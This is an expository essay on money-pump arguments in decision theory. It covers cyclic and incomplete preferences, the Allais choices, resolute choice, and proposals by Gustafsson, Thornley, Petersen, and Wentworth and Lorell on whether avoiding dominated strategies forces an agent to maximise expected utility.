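In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a money pump that works even on an agent with foresight. The exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to a limit of three offers in all, and backward induction leads the agent to accept every one and pay. But the agent has to predict what it would do after refusing an offer it ought to have accepted. An agent that has just made such a mistake may not trust itself to choose well next time. If the agent expects certain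 further mistakes, it should refuse the first offer.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoided this difficulty by putting the payment first. The driver again finds the traveller in San Jose and makes up to three offers, but this time the trading ends if the traveller accepts an offer and continues to the next one if he refuses.

| Offer | If the traveller accepts | If the traveller refuses |
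|---|---|---|
| First: pay $30 and the driver goes away | San Jose, $30 poorer | Second offer |
| Second: a free ride to Oakland | Oakland | Third offer |
| Third: a free ride to San Francisco | San Francisco | San Jose, nothing paid |

The traveller reasons from the bottom of the table. They prefer San Francisco to San Jose, so they would accept the third offer. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to San Francisco, and they prefer Oakland to San Francisco, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to Oakland. They would rather be in San Jose and $30 poorer than in Oakland, so they pay the driver $30 to go away, even though refusing all three offers would have left them in San Jose for free.

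This is a forcing money pump because the traveller's preferences require the payment rather than merely permit it. The argument also doesn't depend on what the traveller would do after a mistake. Suppose the traveller could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. They would then go to San Francisco, so refusing Oakland would have been irrational, which contradicts the assumption. The traveller therefore can't reach the third offer rationally. The same argument applied to the second offer shows that refusing to pay at the start is irrational.

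The exploiter can make the payment as large as they like by adding offers at the start, as long as the traveller's preferences stay the same as the prices rise. Each added offer can be for the next city in the cycle, at a cent more than the traveller would otherwise end up paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a version in which the agent pays more than $1 million. At a cent a step, that would take about a hundred million offers, and the agent would have to foresee them all. Gustafsson thinks even the smallest payment is enough to reveal irrationality.

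The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended cyclic preferences with a rule called self-regulation. An agent following this rule avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would never have picked from the full list of results at the outset. Nobody would pick "San Jose, $30 poorer" from a list that includes "San Jose", so the traveller refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers that the proof above still shows this refusal to be irrational. Ahmed replies that the agent avoids exploitation anyway. Gustafsson rightly calls this irrelevant to whether the preferences are rational, but avoiding exploitation is what matters for selection.

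He does have another pump that works against self-regulation. Suppose the traveller holds a free ticket to one of the three cities, which will be drawn at random with equal chances. Once they arrive, the driver will offer to take them to the city they like better for $20. They will accept wherever they are, leaving them with the same one-third chance of each city and $20 less. Before the draw, the driver offers to go away for $10. Paying $10 is better than losing $20, and self-regulation gives no reason to refuse, since both courses are worse than the free ticket. Yet the traveller could have kept the free ticket by turning down every offer.

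### From cycles to transitivity

All these pumps require a cycle of strict preferences, in which the agent prefers each option to the next and the last to the first. Preferences can also violate transitivity without such a cycle. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who takes sugar in their coffee and cares only about the taste. They can't taste a difference of one lump, so they are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three. This violates transitivity, which requires one lump to be at least as good to them as three, because one is at least as good as two and two is at least as good as three.

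The upfront pump fails here. Suppose the drinker has a cup with three lumps, and the exploiter offers first to go away for a small payment, then to swap the cup for one with one lump, and finally to swap it for one with two. The drinker would be content with either result of the last offer. Neither result is worse than the one-lump cup and one is better, so the drinker would refuse the second offer and therefore has no reason to pay at the start.

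Small charges can repair the argument. Suppose that when the drinker is indifferent between two cups, adding a cent to the price of one makes them prefer the other. We then charge two cents for three lumps, one cent for two lumps, and nothing for one lump. The drinker prefers one lump to two and two to three, because in each case the cup with less sugar is a cent cheaper and tastes the same. But they also prefer three lumps to one, assuming the better taste is worth more than two cents. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the upfront pump works.

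Gustafsson acknowledges that the assumption about the extra cent is a special case of transitivity. Someone might have no preference between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still have none when the Boston trip costs a dollar. He responds that a preference this insensitive to cost behaves like a preferential gap, where the agent prefers neither option and a small improvement to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. He has a different pump for agents with preferential gaps.

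His other repair uses lotteries instead of charges.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Second lottery | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Third lottery | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

In Event 1, the first lottery gives the drinker a better cup than the second, and in the other two events the drinker is indifferent between the cups. If they prefer a lottery that is better in one event and as good in all the others, they prefer the first lottery to the second. By the same reasoning, they prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. When the events are equally likely, all three lotteries give the same chances of each cup, yet the drinker will pay to swap between them.

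Both repairs exclude any loop of preferences and indifferences that contains at least one strict preference. Full transitivity also requires a ranking between the first and last options in a chain. Gustafsson relies on the completeness money pump to establish that ranking, and his argument for the full independence axiom relies on the same pump.

### The Allais choices as a tree

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence. It consists of two choices, one between lotteries L₁ and L₂ and one between L₃ and L₄.

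| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂ because L₁ makes them rich for certain. They also prefer L₄ to L₃ because they will probably get nothing either way and L₄ offers the bigger prize, $5 million. But L₁ and L₂ have the same prize in the last column, as do L₃ and L₄, and without that column the two choices are identical.

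We can turn each choice into a tree by letting the 89% chance play out first. If it comes up, the agent collects $1 million in the first tree or nothing in the second, and makes no choice. If it doesn't, the agent faces the same choice in both trees, between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, however, the agent plans to take the certain million in the first tree, giving L₁, and the gamble in the second, giving L₄.

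An agent that considers only what it can still get will choose the same way in both trees, so it can't follow both plans. If it would take the certain million, it departs from its plan in the second tree, and its choices give it L₃ instead of the L₄ it wanted.

An exploiter can charge for this. Suppose the agent already holds L₄, and prefers L₄ less $1,000 to L₃.

1. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to go away for $1,000.
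2. If the agent refuses and the 89% chance comes up, the agent gets nothing.
3. If the agent refuses and the 11% chance comes up, the exploiter offers to swap the gamble for $1 million.

A sophisticated agent knows it would gladly accept the swap, so refusing to pay would leave it with L₃. It therefore pays the $1,000 to prevent the offer, though it could have kept L₄ for free by refusing both offers. Nine times in ten, L₄ wins nothing and the agent is out $1,000. The price could be far higher, since the average payout is $500,000 for L₄ and only $110,000 for L₃.

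If the agent would take the gamble instead, the trouble arises in the first tree, where the agent would pay to keep L₁. But some agents with Allais preferences may have no preference between the certain million and the gamble. This pump doesn't work against them, so Gustafsson uses a coin toss. Heads gives the agent L₃ and tails L₂. After the toss, the exploiter offers to swap L₃ for L₄, or L₂ for L₁, for $2,000. If the agent's preferences are strong enough, it accepts either way. But a coin toss between L₄ and L₁ has the same overall odds as one between L₃ and L₂: a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The agent would therefore spend $2,000 without improving its overall odds, so it will pay $1,000 before the toss to make the exploiter go away.

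To draw that conclusion, the agent only has to prefer a lottery to the same lottery with every prize reduced. Risk aversion is no reason to reject that preference. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

The same coin toss works against the preferences that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". A coin toss between the two bets they prefer has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow, and so does a coin toss between the two bets they reject.

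An agent might also violate independence more mildly, by preferring A to B but being indifferent between them when each is mixed with a third option, C. Gustafsson reduces this to the earlier case by supposing a slightly worse version of A, called A⁻, that the agent still prefers to B. Mixing A⁻ with C must be worse than mixing A with C. Since the agent is indifferent between the A and B mixtures, transitivity implies that the A⁻ mixture is also worse than the B mixture. The agent therefore prefers A⁻ to B on their own but B to A⁻ in the mixture, the same pattern that let the exploiter charge $1,000.

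### What Gustafsson concedes about continuity

Gustafsson's argument for continuity falls just short of a money pump. It starts with someone who prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to dying, but won't accept any risk of death for a second bar. If this person holds a lottery that yields two bars with a probability very close to 1 and death otherwise, they will pay, say, ten cents to get the two bars for certain. They will still pay ten cents if the risk is a million times smaller. So the exploiter can collect a fixed sum for removing a risk as close to zero as we like.

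Still, the exploiter has sold them something, the removal of a tiny risk of death. Gustafsson grants that the principle against such payments may be less plausible than the principle against paying for what one could have kept for free. He also thinks his argument is compelling only for agents to whom no outcome is infinitely worse than another. An agent that violates continuity may say that death is infinitely worse than a missing chocolate bar.

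Violating continuity need not lead to a sure loss. The known counterexample is an agent that compares lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome, then by their chance of the next-worst if those are equal, and so on up. This agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and no money pump can inflict a sure loss on it, but it violates continuity and so isn't an expected-utility maximiser. Avoiding sure losses therefore requires at most completeness, transitivity and independence.

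### Keeping to a plan

A resolute agent escapes all of these pumps. A resolute traveller sticks to a plan to refuse every offer in the upfront pump and stays in San Jose for free. A resolute agent with Allais preferences plans to take the gamble and does so when the 11% chance comes up, even though the agent then prefers the certain million. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this reply in the 1980s, and Gustafsson examines six versions of it.

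He concentrates on the later node, where the traveller faces the third offer. If the traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose all things considered, then staying put means acting against that preference, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. A defender of resoluteness can say that following the plan serves the traveller's ends better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is no longer relevant when the third offer arrives, because the traveller can then choose only between San Jose and San Francisco, and prefers San Francisco.

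Adopting the plan might instead change what the traveller wants. Gustafsson counts that as a success for his argument, because the traveller had to give up cyclic preferences to avoid paying. It would also partly support the prediction, since the traveller would then choose, at least in that tree, like someone with consistent preferences. Or the plan might make it impossible to do anything else, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. But binding oneself is an extra option, and the exploiter can use a tree where it is missing or too expensive.

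Another natural reply is that the agent might care about keeping to its plans, or about not being exploited, so its past choices affect what it wants now. The economist Mark Machina gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just hand it to either of them. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother gives her the treat without wanting to toss again. Gustafsson agrees that this is rational, but he thinks that's because the mother cares about fairness, which is part of the outcome. He denies that having made a plan is in itself a reason to stick to it. Once the agent has lost the chance to keep San Jose for free, that loss is a sunk cost.

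The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that money-pump arguments apply two standards of success at once. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should pursue whatever it prefers at each moment, while counting the result as a failure makes sense if the agent should do well by its initial preferences. She argues that neither standard supports both steps. Gustafsson replies that we can accept both standards, because they never conflict for an agent that satisfies expected utility theory, and an agent forced to violate one of them is irrational for that reason. This reply is unlikely to persuade someone who accepts only one of the standards.

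Gustafsson makes a reasonable case that resoluteness isn't rational, but he doesn't show that it fails to protect the agent's money. Rabinowicz had already separated these two questions in *Money Pump with Foresight*. He held that a resolute chooser can't be exploited, but that rationality doesn't require resoluteness because rationality concerns each action separately. Gustafsson cites a finding that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly, and says it doesn't worry him because he is defending money-pump arguments rather than money pumps as practical schemes. The finding should worry anyone who expects selection to work through money pumps. If selection removes only the agents that lose money, resolute agents with cyclic preferences will survive.

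### Avoiding loss without the axioms

In *On money pumps* (2001), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden asked whether money pumps justify the usual consistency assumptions about behaviour. They formally defined behaviour as invulnerable if no money pump works against it. An agent that refuses every trade is invulnerable, so they added a requirement of maximal opportunism, which, roughly, stops an agent from avoiding money pumps by passing up gains. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

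A rule much cruder than their framework illustrates how an agent could avoid loss without consistent preferences. Suppose the traveller remembers every city they could have had and what it would have cost. They accept any ride they like unless it would leave them in a city they could have had for less. In the ordinary pump, they take the free rides to San Francisco and Oakland, then refuse to pay $30 for San Jose because they could have stayed there for nothing. If they had started in Oakland, they would have paid the $30. Their choices between pairs of cities go in a circle, but the driver can't make money from them.

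An agent that takes its past options into account can turn down trades that it regards as advantageous or indifferent. This conflicts with a common summary of the theory, given in the forum essay *Money pumping*, that using any alternative to expected utility is "bad for your wealth". That conclusion may hold for the essay's agent, which accepts every such trade.

To recover the standard theory, Cubitt and Sugden had to add two more conditions. Together with maximal opportunism, these imply that there is a choice function (a rule for what the agent picks from each set of options) that fits a complete and transitive ranking and satisfies the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, which is Savage's counterpart of independence, a choice between two acts shouldn't depend on what happens in states where both acts have the same result. The extra conditions must require more than avoiding losses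 and taking gains, because the behaviour described in the first theorem does both without meeting the standard assumptions.

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond derived the ordering and independence from different premises, which involve no exploiter or losses. He considered rules that pick at least one acceptable option at every choice node of a decision tree, and he made three main assumptions.

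1. Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite decision tree that we can build from the consequences in question.
2. Consistency: what the rule recommends at a node is what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
3. Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.

These premises rule out the cycle of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the first tree, the agent can take A at once or go on to a choice between B and C. By consistency it would choose B at the second node, so it never ends up with C. In the second tree, it can take B at once or go on to a choice between A and C, where it would choose C, so it never ends up with A. In the third, it can take C at once or go on to a choice between A and B, where it would choose A, so it never ends up with B. All three trees offer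 the same consequences, so by consequentialism they must lead to the same result. But no result is possible in all three trees, which contradicts the requirement that the rule select something.

The Allais preferences fail for a similar reason. Consistency requires the agent to make the same choice between the certain million and the gamble in both trees. Consequentialism requires it to get the same result when it picks between the whole lotteries at the start. So it can't choose L₁ from the first pair and L₄ from the second.

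The argument for independence needs both consistency and consequentialism. Sophisticated and resolute agents both look ahead, but each gives up one of these conditions. A sophisticated agent with Allais preferences satisfies consistency but violates consequentialism, because it gets L₄ if it chooses between L₃ and L₄ at the start but L₃ if it chooses after the draw. A resolute agent gets L₄ either way, so it satisfies consequentialism, but it violates consistency because its choice after the draw depends on the plan it made before. McClennen's chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (2012) describes Hammond's framework as close to one built from four separate conditions, including separability, which resolute agents reject.

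Hammond opens by calling it "an almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts are valued by their consequences (quoted in Levi 2012, *Consequentialism and sequential choice*). His premise is stronger than that, since an agent who cares only about money can still end up with different amounts when the same options come in a different order.

Hammond (2022) later restated the approach in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, defending it as a way of avoiding foreseeable regret. He borrowed an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed, for a total of $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling until he realises that if he already had the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio. By his own standards, he has made a mistake that costs him money. The memory-keeping traveller's choices also depend on how offers arrive,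 but the traveller never loses anything that could have been kept for free.

Hammond still has to assume continuity to get from an ordering with independence to expected utility, but completeness comes almost automatically because the rule always picks something. If the rule accepts only one of two options, Hammond treats that option as preferred, and if it accepts both, he treats them as equally good. Grilo (2026) points out in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* that an agent that found the two options incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would behave in the same way.

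## Agents that leave some options unranked

An agent that picks arbitrarily between two options it can't compare behaves like an agent that is indifferent between them, but only as long as the options stay the same. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguished the two kinds of agent by whether adding a dollar to one option makes the agent prefer it.

Suppose an agent that likes money is choosing between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. It has no preference between them, but if we add an eleventh bill to one, it will prefer that one, so it was indifferent between the original pots. Now suppose the options are a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album. The agent may have no preference here either, and it may still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. In that case it has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

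Completeness forbids such gaps. An agent that always has to choose something can still violate it. Forced to choose between the egg and the album, the agent might toss a coin, and it might still toss a coin after we added the dollar. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage that Lederman (2023) quotes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a norm.

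One worry about completeness is that nobody has time to form a view on every pair of options. *Money-Pump Arguments* compares the agent to a calculator, which can work out any sum when asked without storing them all. This deals with the limits of memory, but it doesn't help with the egg and the album, where the agent has compared the two and found no ranking.

No single utility function can describe this agent. If having no preference meant equal utility, the egg and the album would have equal utility, and so would the album and the egg plus a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but the agent prefers to have the dollar.

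### Several utility functions in place of one

A set of utility functions can represent an agent that leaves some options unranked, which a single function can't do. The agent prefers X to Y if every function in the set ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks it higher. If some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher, the agent has no preference between them.

Thornley illustrates this with someone who cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. Love might count for anything from 40% to 60% of the total, and money for the rest. Checking the two extremes is enough to compare two options.

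| Career | Love | Money | Score with love at 40% | Score with love at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountant with a raise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The raise is an improvement on both sets of weights. The musician's career is better than the accountant's on only one of them, and the raise doesn't change that. A much bigger raise, one that took the accountant's money score above 15, would make accountancy better on both.

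Lederman lists work on representations like this going back to the 1960s. In most versions that deal with risk, each function assigns a lottery its expected utility, and the agent ranks two lotteries only when all the functions agree on their order. Such an agent satisfies independence but not completeness, so it isn't an expected-utility maximiser.

### A pump that permits a loss

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps. The agent owns the egg (A). A dealer offers to swap it for the album (B), and if the agent accepts, the dealer then offers to swap the album for the egg less one dollar (A−). The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It might therefore accept both offers and end up with the egg and a dollar less, though it could have kept the egg for free.

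This pump is non-forcing because the owner of the egg can refuse either offer without going against a preference, while the taxi passenger in the upfront pump had to pay or go against one. If the owner tosses a fair coin at each offer, it will lose a dollar one time in four. That could be enough for a selection process to act on if such dealers are common, but the agent can avoid the loss without complete preferences by refusing the second swap after making the first.

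In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to improve on this with a forcing version, the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose the agent leaves the egg and the album unranked, and adding a dollar or two to either wouldn't change that. The dealer makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First: pay $1 and the dealer goes away | Egg, $1 poorer | Second offer |
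| Second: pay $2 and the dealer goes away | Egg, $2 poorer | Third offer |
| Third: swap the egg for the album | Album | Fourth offer |
| Fourth: swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | Album, $1 poorer | Egg, nothing paid |

The agent again reasons backwards.

1. At the fourth offer it might do either, since it prefers neither result.
2. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with the album and a dollar less, which is worse than the album, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the album. So it would accept the album.
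3. At the second offer it would be choosing between the album and the egg less $2, and might do either.
4. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with the egg less $2, which is worse than the egg less $1, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers. So it pays the dollar.

Steps 2 and 4 rely on precaution, the principle that an agent shouldn't risk a worse result with no prospect of a better one. Gustafsson concedes that this is less plausible for an agent that is sure it wouldn't later choose the worse result. An agent that knows it would keep the egg at the fourth offer has nothing to guard against, because the only danger is its own later choice. The argument relies on ten principles in all, or somewhat fewer if we assume precaution outright. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that pumps against incompleteness need more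 assumptions than the best pumps against cycles.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence also rely on this pump. In an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he argued that the money pump for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete but works if they are merely indeterminate.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley responds that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has swapped the egg for the album will refuse to swap the album for the egg less a dollar. It had no preference between those two, so refusing does not leave it worse off by its own standards.

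The policy also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. The agent won't pay $2 after turning down the chance to pay $1, and it won't pay a dollar for the album after turning the album down. It can see from the start that it will end up with either the album or the egg without paying anything, so it has no reason to pay the dealer to leave it alone.

Thornley proves that following the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. The policy could then cause trouble in only two ways.

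A policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent turned down earlier won't leave the agent with something worse than what it forbids. Suppose the policy rules out B because B is worse than A, which the agent turned down earlier. If C is worse than B, then by transitivity C is also worse than A, so the policy rules out C as well.

Or the policy might rule out everything the agent can still get. That would mean the agent had turned down A to reach a point where every result was worse than A. An agent that foresees its own choices wouldn't have done that.

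Gustafsson objects that resolute agents with cyclic preferences can avoid paying only by acting against a preference. This objection doesn't apply to agents with gaps in their preferences, because they use their past choices only to break ties. In *Pick the sugar*, the philosopher Seamus Bradley similarly argues that agents can have incomplete preferences and still be rational across a sequence of choices. He bases his argument on a puzzle about a scuba-diving holiday and a safari whose merits the chooser can't compare.

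The agent's behaviour can differ from a maximiser's. It might swap the egg for the album, swap back, and then refuse to trade the egg for the album plus a dollar. A maximiser that made the first two swaps would have to be indifferent between the egg and the album, so it would accept the album plus a dollar.

Thornley's assumptions about foresight suit a debate about rationality, where we can blame an ignorant agent's losses on its ignorance rather than its preferences. For selection, a loss has the same effect whatever its cause. But the policy requires only memory, so an agent that can't foresee the second offer can still refuse it when it arrives, if it remembers that it used to own the egg and paid nothing for it.

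### Petersen's rule for choosing among plans

Memory doesn't prevent every kind of mistake. Suppose the dealer offers to swap the egg for the album, and would then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar (A+). An agent that keeps the egg hasn't turned down anything it prefers, but it has missed a free dollar.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) covers both problems. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. An agent that is both is invulnerable.

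He doesn't assume full transitivity, only that agents satisfy a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, which forbids any loop of "at least as preferred" comparisons that contains a strict preference. Preferences meet this condition exactly when someone could fill in the gaps to get a complete and transitive ranking. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), the philosopher Richard Bradley argues that rationality requires no more than this, and proposes a choice rule called Strong Maximality for agents that satisfy it. The agent first discards every option that it likes less than some other option, then any remaining option that it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one.

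Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies Strong Maximality to plans. At each point, the agent finds the plans that Strong Maximality allows among those still available. It then picks any of these that was not worse, at some earlier point, than another plan available at that point. The agent uses this second test only to choose among plans that Strong Maximality already allows, so it never has to act against a preference.

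In the example with the free dollar, the agent has three plans: keep the egg, swap it for the album and stop, or swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. It prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so it rules out keeping the egg and makes the first swap. It can then stop or swap again, since it has no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar.

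Petersen's results hold for each of the usual ways of planning.

| How the agent plans | Result |
|---|---|
| Myopic, using Strong Maximality | When all outcomes are certain, no pump can force a loss |
| Naive, using Petersen's rule | The agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
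| Sophisticated, using Petersen's rule | The same, without the proviso |
| Resolute | The same, since the agent keeps to its original plan |

Dropping the proviso matters when, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction. Looking back at earlier points is also necessary. Petersen shows that a sophisticated agent that uses plain Strong Maximality can still miss sure gains.

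These results show that an agent doesn't need complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies. They assume that the agent knows its decision tree, or at least has probabilities for every way it might turn out, and can search through all its plans. A simple agent with complete preferences over final outcomes also needs foresight, since it can miss a gain that requires first accepting an unattractive trade.

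### Whether the gaps survive

One worry is that the rule protects the agent by gradually filling in the gaps in its preferences. After giving up the egg for the album, the agent reliably refuses the egg minus a dollar, as if it now preferred the album. After enough such choices, it might behave like a maximiser. Petersen calls this trammelling.

When the agent knows its decision tree, he and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs. They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that stands five metres from both a bale of hay and a bucket of water, which are in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it could have gone to the water instead, and it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. This argument is conceptual, and Petersen says that sceptics may not accept it.

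He also has theorems for an agent that reaches what it thought was the end and discovers that it has further choices. If those choices involve no new outcomes, whatever was arbitrary at the start remains arbitrary. New outcomes can cause some trammelling. Suppose the agent chooses the album over the egg plus a dollar, and the dealer then unexpectedly offers to swap the plain egg for the album. The agent must refuse because it could have had the egg and the dollar, even though it has no preference between the album and the egg.

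Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. Suppose the outcomes fall into separate classes, and the agent can rank outcomes within a class but not across classes. Then however many surprises the agent meets, at least one outcome from each class remains a candidate, and the choice among the candidates stays arbitrary. These candidates are roughly the best outcomes in each class.

This limit covers only some agents with gaps in their preferences. The person choosing between careers can compare being an accountant with a money score of 10 to being one with a score of 20, and the accountant with 20 to the musician, but not the accountant with 10 to the musician. Their options therefore don't fall into separate classes, and the theorem doesn't show how many of their gaps would last. The proofs also leave out chance events, though Petersen expects similar results with them.

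### The committee and its contract

John Wentworth, who coined the term "selection theorem", once held that leaving some options unranked was harmless. He had asked what utility function the world's financial markets maximise, and concluded that they might not have one. The trades a market makes depend on how it reached its present state, so a market of utility-maximising traders can lack a utility function of its own and still be impossible to exploit. Wentworth argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences is like a committee of utility-maximising subagents that accepts a trade only if every member approves.

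The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that this was a mistake, because the members could sign contracts with each other. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) presents the new argument with an example in which they share a pizza.

| Utility to | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

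John and David get three chances to swap the pizza they have for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new pizza. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Before the offers begin, John and David can sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. When they switch from mushroom to anchovy, David gains 2 and John loses 1. When they switch from anchovy to pepperoni, David loses 1 and John gains 2. If both switches happen equally often, both men gain. The contract also completes their joint preferences, which now rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

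The swaps may not happen equally often. Suppose that over many evenings John and David get 20 offers to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they accepted every offer, David would gain 40 from the first kind of swap and lose 60 from the second, so he wouldn't sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one third. On average, they then make 20 swaps of each kind, which leaves the number of anchovy evenings unchanged and turns 20 mushroom evenings into pepperoni evenings. Each man expects to gain 20.

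The same trick works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. If such a gap remains after the draw, the members have a reason to sign another contract. The process stops only when there are no gaps left, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that the preferences then fit a utility function. They conclude that a system that avoids dominated strategies must maximise utility.

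The utility function in this argument ranks only the toppings. The options are sorted into groups and the groups are numbered in order, which doesn't show how the system compares lotteries. So even if the argument succeeds, it supports completeness but not independence or continuity.

The argument also assumes a particular way of handling gaps. John and David consider one swap at a time and refuse it unless both prefer the new pizza. Thornley objected that the loss comes from this myopic veto rule, not from the gaps. He proposed a rule called Caprice, which applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent rejects a sequence if there is another whose result every utility function ranks higher, then picks arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that follows Caprice and knows both swaps are coming will never keep the mushroom pizza, so it doesn't need a contract to prevent that loss.

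Bargaining can also fail. Wentworth and Lorell note that members with different beliefs about future offers may not find odds that suit them both, although they might use bets or insurance to get round the problem. They also point out that anyone who could arrange the missing contracts in a real market could take a share of the gains. If those contracts are still missing, they may cost more than they are worth. A committee that can't agree and keeps using vetoes will go on missing sure gains, though no money pump can take what it already has.

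### When the agent doesn't know which offers will come

Wentworth replied to Thornley that real agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make. John and David may have to decide whether to accept anchovy before they know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni.

Thornley answered by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the accountant can become a musician, and there is a 10% chance that they will then go back to accountancy with the raise. The average result of switching is 9 for love and 1.1 for money. If love gets 40% of the weight, switching scores 4.26 and staying scores 6. If love gets 60%, switching scores 5.84 and staying scores 4. The two sets of weights rank the options differently, so the agent has no preference and can stay an accountant without following a dominated strategy.

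A critic objected that staying put should count as dominated. If the agent switches, it will end up with either a career it can't compare to its present one or a better-paid version of its present one, so switching can't turn out worse and might turn out better.

Francis and Gustafsson show what is wrong with this principle. Consider three gambles that depend on three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
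|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Accountant with a raise | Musician | Accountant |
| Second gamble | Accountant | Accountant with a raise | Musician |
| Third gamble | Musician | Accountant | Accountant with a raise |

In State 1 the first gamble gives a better result than the second, and in the other two states the agent can't compare the results. By the critic's principle, it should prefer the first gamble to the second. By the same reasoning, it should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. These preferences are cyclic, so the upfront pump would force the agent to pay. An agent with gaps is therefore safer if it rejects the critic's principle, even though it will sometimes wish afterward that it had switched.

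### An outside optimiser

Thornley argues that money pumps give an agent no reason to rank the options it leaves unranked. An agent that can see the trades ahead can avoid the loss by choosing the right sequence, while one that can't won't notice that it has lost anything and so has no reason to change.

This counts against the idea that agents will reform themselves, but selection doesn't depend on the agent noticing. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a short-sighted system might make the trades, with its preferences shaped in advance by a designer, evolution or a training process. Thornley accepts that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid, but denies that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to produce them.

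Suppose a short-sighted agent picks between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, an agent that picks B will later get the chance to swap it for A+, so picking A is a mistake. In the other, an agent that picks A will later get the chance to swap it for B+, so picking B is a mistake. If the agent picks A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so giving it a fixed preference for A or B doesn't reduce that chance.

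If the probability of the first situation is 0.6 instead, an optimiser can reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.4 by making the agent always pick B. To reduce it further, the optimiser has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight doesn't need complete preferences. So selection could favour complete preferences in simple agents that face a lopsided mix of offers, but the case for complete preferences weakens as agents get better at planning.

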